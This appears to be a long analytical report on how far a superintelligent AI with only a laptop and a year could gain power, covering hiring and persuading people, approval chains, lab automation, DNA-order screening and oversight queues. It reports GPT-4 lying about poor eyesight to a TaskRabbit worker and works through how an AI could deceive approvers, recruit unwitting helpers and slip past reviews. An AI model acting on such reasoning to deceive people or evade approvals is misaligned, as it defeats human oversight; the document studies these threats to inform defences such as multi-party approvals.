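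In a 2023 safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 got a worker from TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that keeps bots off websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. A researcher had to operate TaskRabbit for the model.

Some services now cater to AI customers. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for errands. Many people signed up but found little work. A *Wired* reporter who joined that month got no offers even at $5 an hour, and the tasks he found for himself were mostly publicity for AI companies.

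In April 2026, Andon Labs, which had also set up the office shop that Claude ran, opened a shop in San Francisco with an AI manager. The AI advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two employees. One shop is a small sample, but it suggests that AI can already manage the conversations involved in hiring. However, Andon Labs signed the lease, provided the money and is the employees' legal employer, and a superintelligent system at a laptop would not have a company to do these things for it.

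A superintelligent system would also lack money to hire people. At $20 an hour, $1,000 pays for 50 hours of work, and employing a thousand people for one 40-hour week would cost $800,000. Copies of the system could supervise all of them at once. No single person could do that, but a company with enough managers could, and it would pay the same wages as the system. The system's advantage in hiring therefore depends on how much money it has already earned or stolen.

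Hired people can also get around identity checks. Criminals pay money mules to receive stolen money in their own bank accounts and pass it on, and some mules think they have taken an ordinary job. In 2023, police in an operation coordinated by Europol, the EU's police agency, made over 1,000 arrests and identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters, or about 23 mules per recruiter. A system could recruit many more, and could give each worker such a small part of a plan that it looked harmless. But each extra worker is another person who might wonder what the work is for and tell somebody.

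### One approver or three

Sceptics reply that persuading one person often isn't enough. Under separation of duties, a deceived clerk can prepare a payment, but someone else must approve it. Those who expect a large advantage answer that a system can approach thousands of people at once and needs only a few to agree.

Both are right about different targets. Suppose each approach has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others:

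- If the system needs any one of 500 people, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. It succeeds about 99% of the time.
- If it needs three particular approvers to agree, the chance is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

The system could try other companies, but if each had three approvers, it would have to approach nearly 700,000 companies for a 50% chance of success. Approaching many targets therefore helps most where only one person has to agree. AISI's test agents used fake identities to pressure an open-source maintainer, who refused, but thousands of other projects also have a single maintainer.

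The one-in-a-million estimate is too low, though, because approvers influence each other. If the first approver's agreement gives each of the others a 50% chance of agreeing, the chance that all three approvers at one company agree rises to 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 400. An attacker who tried 500 such companies would have about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. Fideuram's head of treasury probably found the transfers more believable because the chairman was asking for them.

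The 99% may be too high for a similar reason. If 500 people receive versions of the same story and it has a mistake anyone would notice, they will all refuse. In the extreme case, where a story fools either everyone or nobody, 500 attempts are no better than one. A superintelligence could reduce this problem by writing a different story for each person, if it knew enough about them.

The system could also try the same person again. With 100 independent attempts on each of three approvers, it would win over all three about 25% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because somebody who has refused a strange request twice will be suspicious of the third. Suppose each attempt also has a 2% chance of being reported, and one report ends the campaign. If the system works on the approvers one after another, its chance of winning over all three falls from 25% to about 3%. The same risk would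 cut its chance of winning over any one of 500 people from 99% to about 33%.

Copies of the system could avoid part of this problem by approaching everyone at once. At 14 minutes each, 500 conversations would take one person about 117 hours, or three working weeks, which leaves plenty of time for a warning to spread. Five hundred copies could finish them all in 14 minutes. But the copies would need accounts and phone numbers, and messaging services block senders who contact too many strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that a very persuasive AI may still be unable to reach the people it wants to persuade.

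A system might achieve more by having its copies build trust slowly than by having them act quickly. A person or group using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years as a helpful contributor to xz, a free file-compression program that many computers depend on, and gained enough trust to release new versions of it. In 2024, Jia Tan added hidden code that could have given an attacker control of many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it before it had spread widely, while investigating why his logins were taking half a second longer. One person could maintain only a few such relationships for two years. A system with enough computing power could maintain thousands, though in the laptop case it would have only one year.

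## Acting on the physical world through a computer

A person with a laptop can have many things made by other people. They can upload a drawing and get a machined metal part in the post a week later, or order a few circuit boards for less than the price of lunch. Some large companies own no factories and pay other firms to build what they design. A superintelligent system with some money and a delivery address could do the same, and could produce designs much faster than a person. But people who expect a large advantage often imagine the system going further and using a few small orders to get a technology that nobody else has.

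### The mail-order scenario

The best-known version comes from Yudkowsky. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a post on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, summarizes it. A system designs molecules, orders them by email from laboratories that make them for customers, and gets a person to combine them. The molecules form a primitive microscopic machine that follows the system's instructions and builds better machines, which then build even better ones.

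The story works only if all of these are true:

- The system can design the molecules without doing experiments.
- The laboratories fill the order.
- Somebody is willing to combine what arrives.
- The result works at the first attempt, or very nearly.

It also assumes that such machines are possible. Genewein and colleagues point out that some logically possible arrangements of matter can't exist in a finite space with finite energy. They say nobody can be certain that a superintelligence could reshape matter at will with tiny robots.

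If each of the four assumptions had an independent 50% chance of being true, the whole story would have about a 6% chance of being true. But Yudkowsky has called a similar story a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, because it would probably think of something better than he can. That's a fair point, but it makes the claim hard to test, since he can answer any flaw in the story by supposing that a superintelligence would find a better plan.

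One reader of MIRI's post replied that a proper analysis should start with at least a couple of pages on the technology available to the AI. Another wrote a parody set in 1920 in which an AI takes over the world by doing arithmetic over the phone. The parody works because everyone else soon had fast arithmetic too.

Finding a helper is probably the easiest part, because people readily take odd jobs online. Designing without experiments and succeeding at the first attempt are much harder. They are closely linked, because a system that can't test a design has to get it right by calculation alone.

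### How far calculation can replace experiment

Physicists have known the equation that governs electrons in molecules for about a century, but it is hard to solve. If a computer describes space with a grid of 1,000 points, ten in each direction, it needs 1,000 numbers to describe one electron. Electrons affect each other, so the computer has to store a number for every combination of positions, and each extra electron multiplies the total by 1,000. A water molecule has ten electrons and takes 10^30 numbers. Caffeine has 102 and takes 10^306, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Some methods shrink these totals, but not nearly enough.

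Chemists therefore use approximations. With one popular method, computing time grows with roughly the cube of the number of electrons, so if a calculation takes a minute, one with ten times as many electrons takes about 17 hours. With a more accurate method, computing time grows with the seventh power, and the same increase would turn a minute into 19 years. The faster method can be badly wrong about some properties, and chemists often can't tell how wrong it is for a new material until somebody makes the material and measures it.

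Rough simulations still save many experiments. If a company has 1,000 candidate materials, a simulation might rule out 990, so the laboratory only has to make ten. A superintelligence might find better approximations and reduce the ten to two, but in the mail-order scenario it has to identify the one correct material.

### AlphaFold's shortcut

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, is the best reply to the argument that predicting physical systems takes too much computation. A protein is a long chain of small units that folds into a particular shape, and simulating the folding atom by atom is impractically slow for most proteins. AlphaFold learned patterns that make most of that calculation unnecessary. In a 2020 contest, it predicted shapes from the order of the units with a median score of about 92 out of 100. The organisers considered a score of about 90 as good as a laboratory measurement.

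The mail-order scenario starts with the system solving protein folding, which many people once thought would take an impractical amount of computing. AlphaFold solved much of the problem with a modest amount, so other chemistry problems that seem too hard to compute may also turn out to be easier than expected.

AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. At a common estimate of $100,000 each, those measurements cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that a system can learn much more from experiments than people had, but it does little to support the idea that a system could do without them.

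Other people have already made the measurements for proteins, and anyone with a laptop can download the data. It is harder to work on things that nobody has measured. *Kuria „biologijos ChatGPT* (2025), from the Lithuanian news site Lrytas, quotes Frances Ding of the University of California, Berkeley, who says that biology models learn mostly from well-studied species such as mice and humans, and make worse predictions about the rest of life. She said the models had become more complex since AlphaFold but not much better. The company Basecamp is trying to fill the gap by collecting samples from more than 120 places in 26 countries, including the water under Arctic ice. A system with a laptop would have to pay somebody to collect such samples.

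Designing a new protein is a closer test of the scenario than predicting the shape of an existing one. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* described proteins that Claude had designed to stick to chosen targets. Some of these proteins stuck several times more tightly than the best published result. Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Between 22% and 35% of its designs worked, depending on the set-up, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. The figures are Anthropic's own, but two outside laboratories did the tests.

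These results are impressive, and they also show how much testing matters. Suppose a machine needs ten such parts, and each design has a 30% chance of working:

- If the system orders one version of each part, the chance that all ten work is 0.3^10, or about six in a million.
- If it orders 20 versions of each and somebody tests them all, the chance of getting at least one working version of every part is about 99%.

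So 200 tests turn a hopeless plan into a good one, at least for the parts. Greater skill could replace some of the testing. If 95% of the system's designs worked, all ten parts would work on the first attempt about 60% of the time. But making a protein stick to something is much easier than making ten parts work together as a machine, and nobody has data for learning how to build machines that don't exist yet.

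### Why hard problems don't rule out a large advantage

Some sceptics make a more general argument from computational complexity, the study of how fast the work grows as a problem gets bigger. If the work grows steeply enough, even a far better system could solve only slightly bigger problems than people can, and would gain little by doing so. The writer Ramez Naam gives the example of chemistry, where simulating molecules is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s.

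In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen replies that many of the proofs concern the worst case and exact answers, which people seldom need. For example, finding the shortest route through a very large number of cities is famously hard, but by 2007 programmers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. A system can also use more or better hardware, and small advantages can build on each other. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity, not perfect solutions.

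Branwen also argues that a system can often change a problem to make it easier. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow lines painted on the floor. This matters a lot for chemistry, because a designer only has to find one molecule that behaves predictably and does the job, rather than predict how every molecule will behave. Similarly, an engineer can design a steel bridge without knowing how much weight a pile of driftwood will hold. Protein designers already favour unusually stable shapes, partly because they are easier to predict.

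I/O speed, memory and cleverness all help with this kind of search, so Branwen is right that complexity doesn't prevent a large advantage. But a computer can work out how good an approximate route through the cities is by comparing its length with a proven minimum. With a new kind of molecule, somebody usually has to make some of it to find out how good an approximation is.

Chaos limits weather forecasts but matters less inside a beaker. Each molecule's path is chaotic, but a chemist needs only averages, such as temperature or reaction speed, and those are often easy to predict. Outside the beaker, conditions keep changing and the averages change with them. A machine that works in a clean flask may fail in a muddy field, and the system can't work out what is in the mud by reasoning alone.

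### An enzyme in somebody else's data

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery that needed no new measurements and was made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that 949 agent sessions searched a huge protein database for 21.5 hours without human help. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, they found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for a closer look, which would take an expert weeks or even months.

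An agent noticed a row of repeated DNA beside one of these genes. The row resembles the pattern that led scientists to CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. The gene belongs to a bacteria-infecting virus that researchers had found on American pig farms. They published the virus's genome in 2021 and identified the enzyme, but didn't describe the repeats. The data had been public for five years, but collecting it had required someone to visit the farms.

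Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen then objected that his team had made the discovery earlier. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude and that he said the new finding matched it. He had studied these enzymes for four years and had given Claude drafts of his thesis, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. He worries that Anthropic used the drafts to train later models. Anthropic replied that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't access them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

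If Claude found the repeats independently, that is good evidence for claim (a), that a system does what people can do but faster. Comparing 21.5 hours with four years would exaggerate the difference, because Mestre's team did more in those four years than look for one pattern. The finding doesn't support claim (b), that a system can do what no single person could, because according to Mestre, people had already done it. If Claude did draw on his drafts, the finding is evidence of very little.

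Anthropic also tested how reliably seven of its models noticed the repeats. When researchers pasted the DNA into the prompt, the four most capable models noticed them at least 90% of the time. When the models got the same DNA in files, along with analysis tools, one model noticed the repeats in only 32% of attempts, often because it never read a long enough stretch. ARTEMIS, the hacking agent, had a similar weakness: it missed some flaws that it could find after someone gave it a hint.

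Nobody knows what the system does, regardless of who found it first. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but said they don't demonstrate gene editing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Determining its function takes laboratory work, and human scientists did all of Anthropic's experiments.

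### Laboratories that AI systems run

A system that could run a laboratory itself wouldn't need a human experimenter. Robots have done some laboratory work for years. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley reported that their A-Lab, in which AI software directs robots, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new and that the software had analyzed some of the measurements incorrectly.

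A more convincing result came in February 2026 from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with an automated laboratory. GPT-5 designed experiments, got the results back and designed the next round. Over six rounds, the laboratory ran more than 36,000 reactions, which would take a technician setting up 100 a day by hand about a year. The cost of making one protein fell by 40%. People still handled the chemicals and improved some of the procedures, and the result covers only that protein.

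This kind of work suits a fast system because robots can test hundreds of mixtures at once and a computer can read the results. It also changes what access the system has, because Ginkgo spent years building that laboratory and decides who may use it. On the broad reading of "same access", the person could use the same robots and ask an AI to plan the experiments.

Anthropic is studying whether AI can control laboratory robots with little human involvement, according to The Insider. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, hasn't ruled out letting Claude operate the equipment one day. If many laboratories let AI control their robots, a system with a laptop could have more experiments done without a person seeing each one. It would still need an account, money and a laboratory with the right equipment.

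### Whether a helper could do the work

If the system can't use a robot, it can send instructions to a person. The best evidence on how well this works comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a well-equipped laboratory for eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that resemble parts of making a virus. Half could use the internet but no AI, while the other half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

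The main outcome was finishing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show whether AI helped, since two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

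People with AI did get further before they failed. More of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. However, the models often gave them wrong details on a task that needed exact ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which is plausible because the work depends on seeing how somebody holds a tool.

The trial is decent evidence that doing well on written biology tests doesn't make a model good at guiding a beginner through lab work. It is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence. Newer models are far better, and a superintelligent system might watch through a camera and correct each mistake as it happened. It also wouldn't have to rely on beginners. Many companies do experiments for paying customers, and their staff already have the skills the participants lacked, although $1,000 wouldn't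 buy many of their hours. The helper in Yudkowsky's story also has a simpler job than the participants did, because the system has already done the hard part in the design.

### Suppliers that check their orders

Companies that make DNA to order can refuse a customer. Many of the largest belong to a consortium, founded in 2009, whose members compare each order with the DNA of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This approval step has gaps, because not every supplier belongs to the consortium and many countries don't require screening. In a test reported in 2024, MIT researchers placed orders that suppliers should have questioned, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them.

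AI can make screening harder. In October 2025, researchers from Microsoft and other organisations reported that some screening software missed dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. They ran the test entirely on computers, without making any of the proteins. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

Screening would do less against the mail-order scenario, because a machine that nobody has thought of wouldn't be on any list of known dangers. Checks on the customer might matter more. Many suppliers ask which university or company an order comes from and won't ship to a private address, so the system would need a helper with a laboratory job, or a convincing company. It would need one for every round of orders, and each round would give suppliers another chance to ask questions.

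### Who repairs the machines

Even if a system could get all the laboratory work it needed done, it would still run on computers that people maintain. While training a model on 16,384 data-centre chips in 2024, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Roughly 220 came from faults in the chips or their memory. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would develop a fault each year. If the 30 million AI workers that Karnofsky's computing budget could support each used one chip, those chips would develop more than 7,000 faults a day. Software can often restart a chip or move its work to another one, but somebody has to replace the broken ones.

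Making replacements is harder still. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine has about 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. The chips also need electricity, and keeping the power on can take many people. After Hurricane Helene hit the United States in 2024, more than 50,000 workers went out to restore power, often on roads covered by floodwater and fallen trees.

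Robots are a long way from doing this. About 4.7 million industrial robots were working in factories in 2024, but most repeat the same movements in a place that people arranged for them. Humanoid robots are more flexible but much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 in 2025. The American company Figure said its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory over 11 months, which is useful work but the same job each time.

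In a test in October 2025, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter watched a $20,000 home robot take five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. A person was controlling it remotely the whole time, so its slowness probably had more to do with its body and controls than with a lack of intelligence. This is a reason to doubt the common argument that robots lack intelligence more than hardware, and that a superintelligence could therefore do far more with the same bodies. That argument may still be partly true.

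Robot production could grow quickly if somebody with a lot of money wanted it to. In 1941, Ford started building a bomber factory at Willow Run in Michigan, and by 1944 it was finishing a plane about every hour. A superintelligence might plan a similar expansion better than Ford did, but Ford also had about 40,000 workers at Willow Run and the support of a government at war.

### Replacing people or depending on them

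Sceptics sometimes argue that a system could never become very powerful because it would need people to keep its computers running. This is a good objection to a story in which the system gets rid of everybody next year. Without repairs, the electricity would fail in most places within days or weeks, and the system would shut down. Anyone who tells such a story has to explain what would do the repairs, and the microscopic machines in Yudkowsky's scenario are one attempt at an answer.

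The objection is much weaker against a system that wants only to gain power. Presidents and billionaires also depend on electricians whose jobs they can't do. The people who maintain the grid do it for wages and because they want electricity themselves, and they wouldn't stop just because one customer was an AI. In the laptop case, which lasts a year, the system would gain more by paying its bills on time than by trying to replace anybody.

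The system's dependence on people gives them some leverage, but only if they know what it is doing and agree to act. A power company can disconnect one data centre in minutes, although back-up generators might keep it running for a day or two. If the system's copies were spread over a hundred data centres that also served hospitals, banks and shops, disconnecting them all would hurt a lot of people, and many of them would argue against it.

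## How much of the advantage survives waiting times and approvals

Suppose a project takes a person 20 days of work and five days of unavoidable waiting, perhaps for a part to arrive or an official to approve a permit. The person finishes in 25 days. A system that works 1,000 times faster does the work in about half an hour but still has to wait, so it finishes in 5.02 days, which is only about five times faster overall.

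Extra speed soon stops helping much. A system ten times faster than the person would finish in seven days, and one a million times faster would still need just over five. The general rule is Amdahl's law, which *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) applies to hardware design. If work takes up a share f of the original time, and the work goes s times faster, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. In the example f is 0.8, so even infinite speed would make the project only 1 / 0.2, or five, times faster.

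The formula assumes that everything happens in sequence. Wang points out that in real projects the total time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. Small changes to the example make a big difference:

| Change to the project | Person | System | System's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 days | 5.02 days | 5 times |
| The waiting runs alongside the work | 20 days | 5 days | 4 times |
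| The waiting is five one-day waits that run at once | 21 days | 1.02 days | 21 times |
| Another plan needs ten times the work but no waiting | 25 days, on the old plan | 0.2 days | 125 times |
| The waiting disappears | 20 days | 0.02 days | 1,000 times |

The fourth case is easy to overlook. A programmer who needs a colleague's code might sensibly wait five days for it, while a fast system could write its own version in an afternoon. Listing the delays in a person's plan therefore doesn't show how long a system would have to wait, because the system might choose a plan that no person would consider.

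### A year of projects

The laptop case lasts a year, or about 250 working days. If each project needs the result of the one before, the person finishes ten projects and the system finishes 49. Suppose each project makes the next result 10% better. The person's results end up 2.6 times as good as at the start, and the system's about 107 times as good, so finishing about five times as many projects leads to results about 40 times as good. But even an infinitely fast system would finish only 50 projects.

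Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies this kind of loop for AI systems that help to build better AI systems. He shows that if each round takes at least some minimum time, capability can't reach infinity by a fixed date, however much each round adds, though it could still grow extremely fast. The minimum varies widely between loops. Ord estimates that redesigning the software around a model could take seconds, improving how a model is trained months, and replacing today's chip-printing technology decades. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit with different equations: once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle determines how quickly gains can compound. Both results come from mathematical models of idealised loops, not from measurements of real ones.

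If the projects don't depend on each other, the system can start the next one while it waits. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) calls this the counterpoint to Amdahl's law, since AI agents can do more routine work in the same time instead of finishing one job sooner. In 250 days, a person who never sat idle would finish 12 projects and the system about 12,000, which restores the whole thousandfold advantage.

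Some jobs can't be divided like this. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that certain problems, including some simulations of physical systems, have to be solved one step at a time, so running more copies can't shorten them. Running 12,000 projects would also mean 12,000 requests that somebody has to approve.

### When approvals form a queue

The five days of waiting won't stay at five if the person who approves requests gets too many of them. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treat human review as a queue. If requests arrive at random, the average wait is:

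ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × the average time per request

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's capacity that the requests use, and c measures how much the requests vary in length. Suppose a request takes an hour on average and c is 1. If the reviewer is busy half the time, a new request waits one hour. At 90% it waits nine hours, and at 99% it waits 99 hours. If requests arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them, the queue keeps growing. A few very long requests raise c, and if c is 3, each of these waits is five times as long.

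A fast system that sends many requests would therefore spend most of its time waiting for its own earlier requests to be reviewed. But Bartolucci and Vivo also find that it would be rational for an overloaded reviewer to check less, by letting through requests that look only moderately risky. So too many requests can make an approval step slower, less strict, or both.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer got accepted. The company nearly reached the goal after ten months. By then it was handling 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

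AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get through human review than other changes of similar size by the same author. The company kept up mainly by sending work around its human reviewers:

- The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.
- The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

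The share of changes that engineers later had to undo didn't rise, so the looser checks may have done little harm. However, He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many kinds of defect.

This is one company that was very keen on AI and wanted the changes its reviewers were holding up. A bank has much less reason to approve a stranger's online payments with little scrutiny. Still, the case shows that an approval is not always a fixed delay, because the people in charge can remove it when it becomes inconvenient.

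### Choosing what to test

So far we have assumed that the system is faster than a person but no more skilled. Greater skill could also reduce the number of waits, because somebody who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. Luuk has built a model of this.

An agent has a pool of hypotheses, and a share r of them are productive, meaning that testing one brings an improvement. The agent's intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β, the agent picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random, and succeeds with probability r. Its chance of a productive pick is therefore:

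π = β + (1 − β)r

Suppose that one hypothesis in ten is productive. A superintelligent agent with β = 0.9 has a 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 chance of picking a productive one, compared with 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 for a regular agent with β = 0.1. Each test takes both agents the same time, so the superintelligent agent reaches its next success 0.91 / 0.19, or about 4.8, times sooner on average.

The advantage depends on how hard the search is. If every hypothesis is productive, both agents always succeed and the advantage disappears. As r approaches zero, random picks almost never work, and the ratio approaches its upper limit for these two agents, 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

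In this model, thinking takes no time, so it leaves out the advantage of faster thinking in the 20-and-5-day example. To combine the two, suppose the five days of waiting consist of about five one-day tests, the average number needed by an agent with a 0.19 chance of success on each. The superintelligent agent would need about 1.1 tests. If it also did the 20 days of work 1,000 times faster, it would finish in about 1.12 days, making it 22 times faster than the person instead of five.

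### Six simulated searches

Luuk then ran simulations with 100 real hypotheses, some of which the agent can't test until it has confirmed others. Most scenarios also include dead ends, which are hypotheses that never help. A test takes one unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. In two scenarios, ten of the hypotheses that unlock the most others also need an approval, so testing them takes 20 times as long in the digital scenario and five times as long in the physical one.

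The table shows the average time, over 100 runs, that an agent took to make every improvement it could find. The random agent almost always picks a hypothesis at random, and the perfect agent always picks the best one available.

| Scenario | Random | Regular | Superintelligent | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no dead ends | 22.8 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 |
| The same, with three dead ends per real hypothesis | 300 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 |
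| Digital, little knowledge, nine dead ends per real hypothesis | 814 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| Digital, with approvals | 927 | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| Physical, little knowledge, nine dead ends per real hypothesis | 80,626 | 8,753 | 979 | 902 |
| Physical, with approvals | 79,062 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 |

In the first two scenarios, adding dead ends raises the superintelligent agent's advantage over the regular one from 1.8 to 7.5 times. The advantage grows because the regular agent wastes so much time on them, while the superintelligent agent's speed hardly changes.

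Even an agent that makes perfect choices has to wait for test results. It needs 902 units in the physical scenario and 9.4 in the digital one, mainly because each physical test takes 100 times as long. Luuk sees this as a dilemma for anyone who expects a superintelligence to transform the physical world within days. Intelligence gives a large advantage only when the search is hard, and in the physical world a hard search usually needs slow tests.

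### Whether approvals slow the stronger agent more

Approvals cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the random one from 77.2 to 18.0 times in the digital scenario, and from 82.4 to 42.8 times in the physical one. Luuk concludes that approvals slow superintelligent agents disproportionately.

Approvals add less time to the superintelligent agent's work than to the regular agent's. In the digital scenario, they add 41 units to the superintelligent agent's time and 56 to the regular agent's, although the superintelligent agent then takes 4.9 times as long as before and the regular agent only 1.6 times as long. In the physical scenario, they add 867 and 1,340 units respectively. The superintelligent agent's lead therefore grows, from about 80 units to 95 in the digital scenario.

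The ratio shrinks because adding a similar delay to a short time and a long time always brings them proportionally closer. Approvals don't help ordinary people catch up in these simulations, though the ratios alone could give that impression.

Approvals can still make the most difference to the stronger agent if there is a deadline. Suppose a physical test takes a month. Without approvals, the superintelligent agent finishes in about ten months and the regular agent in more than seven years. With approvals, the superintelligent agent takes about a year and a half. The laptop case lasts one year, so the superintelligent agent would succeed only without approvals, while the regular agent would fail either way.

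### How far to trust the model

These are simulations of an abstract search, and Luuk says they aren't an empirical model of real AI systems. Nobody measured the β of a person or an AI. The ceiling of nine follows entirely from giving the regular agent 0.1 and the superintelligent one 0.9. If the person's value were 0.009, the ceiling would be 100, and if it were 0.5, the ceiling would be less than two. We likewise learn little from the small gap between the superintelligent and perfect agents, because a scale that ends at 1 leaves no room for anything much better than 0.9.

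The agents also share one list of hypotheses. A superintelligence might think of a hypothesis that isn't on the person's list, and that could be its most important advantage.

The agents also can't design a better test. Finding one faulty part among 1,000 takes about 500 tests if each test checks one part, but only ten if each can check half of the remaining parts. If the system thought of this and the person didn't, the person would need 50 times as many tests, well above the ceiling of nine. Luuk replies that the perfect agent already needs close to the minimum number of tests, so better-designed tests couldn't reduce the number much. This is a fair defence of the 902 units as a minimum, but not of the ceiling on the ratio.

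Even the 902-unit figure depends on every test taking the same time. If the perfect agent spent 300 units developing a method that cut each later test from 100 units to ten, it would finish in about 390 units. Luuk notes that testing a new method also takes time, but accepts that the simulation can't represent this kind of gain.

The model has no parallel copies either. Luuk argues that running many experiments at once doesn't make any single one finish sooner, and that it takes more money and permissions. Both points are right, but how parallel tests would change the comparison depends on the goal. If the regular agent could test ten hypotheses at once, each with a 0.19 chance of success, it would have an 88% chance of at least one success per round, nearly as good as one test by the superintelligent agent. So when one success is enough, a rich person can make up for choosing hypotheses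 badly. When the goal needs many separate successes, the superintelligent agent keeps its lead, and both finish sooner.

Two other omissions are the reuse of earlier results in new combinations and discovery by reasoning alone. On reasoning, Luuk cites the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. The example works well for physics but less well for mathematics, which Luuk accepts as an exception. Claude's attack on the HAWK signature scheme also needed no laboratory.

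The simulation's approvals are unrealistic because they always arrive after a fixed delay. A real official can refuse, which could stop a plan completely, but an attacker can also deceive the official or bypass the approval.

### Routes that stay inside computers

Luuk makes an exception for purely digital routes. A system that attacks software can test many ideas at once, at computer speed, so it could have a large advantage and finish quickly. The examples include automatic financial transfers and changes to cloud computers that need only the right login. In such cases the system might do the damage before anybody could respond.

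Not every digital route is this fast. The newest models took a median of about 15 hours to get through AISI's Zero Energy network, even with no security team trying to stop them. Some digital systems respond slowly, limit how often anyone can make an attempt, or need approval from a separate system. Thieves who move stolen money digitally still have to get it past other people's controls.

Luuk recommends putting "physics in the loop", for example by requiring a physical key or several people's agreement before an important action. The simulation probably understates how much this would slow a digital attack, because its approvals take only 20 times as long as a test. If a test took one second, a manager would decide in 20 seconds. A manager who took a day would delay the attack far more, as long as the system needed that manager's approval.

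The main difficulty is getting organisations to accept the delay. Luuk expects commercial pressure to gradually weaken approvals, and this more or less happened within a year at the software company that let changes bypass its human reviewers.

### Whether every system has a way in

Some people think approvals would fail anyway. They argue that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw that leads to control of whatever matters most, and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk agrees that if they are right, restricting what a superintelligence may do would ultimately be futile, and safety would depend on it not wanting to misuse its abilities.

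But Luuk denies that a system could get past an approval quickly just because it is superintelligent. The system would also have to find a suitable flaw, have the information and access to exploit it, and act before anybody responds. Whether it can do all of this depends on the target.

This is a good answer to a claim about every system, but it is less reassuring about ordinary ones. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in a single month, so it would be unwise to assume that any large program has none left. Acting quickly also matters less in the laptop case, because a superintelligent system with a year could look for a flaw slowly and use it only when everything else was ready.

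Defenders only need the part that enforces the approval to be secure, though. A small device that releases a payment only after two people have signed could run on a program short enough to prove correct, as has been done for the operating-system core seL4. A superintelligence would then have to attack the hardware or, as the thieves did at Bybit, deceive the people who sign.
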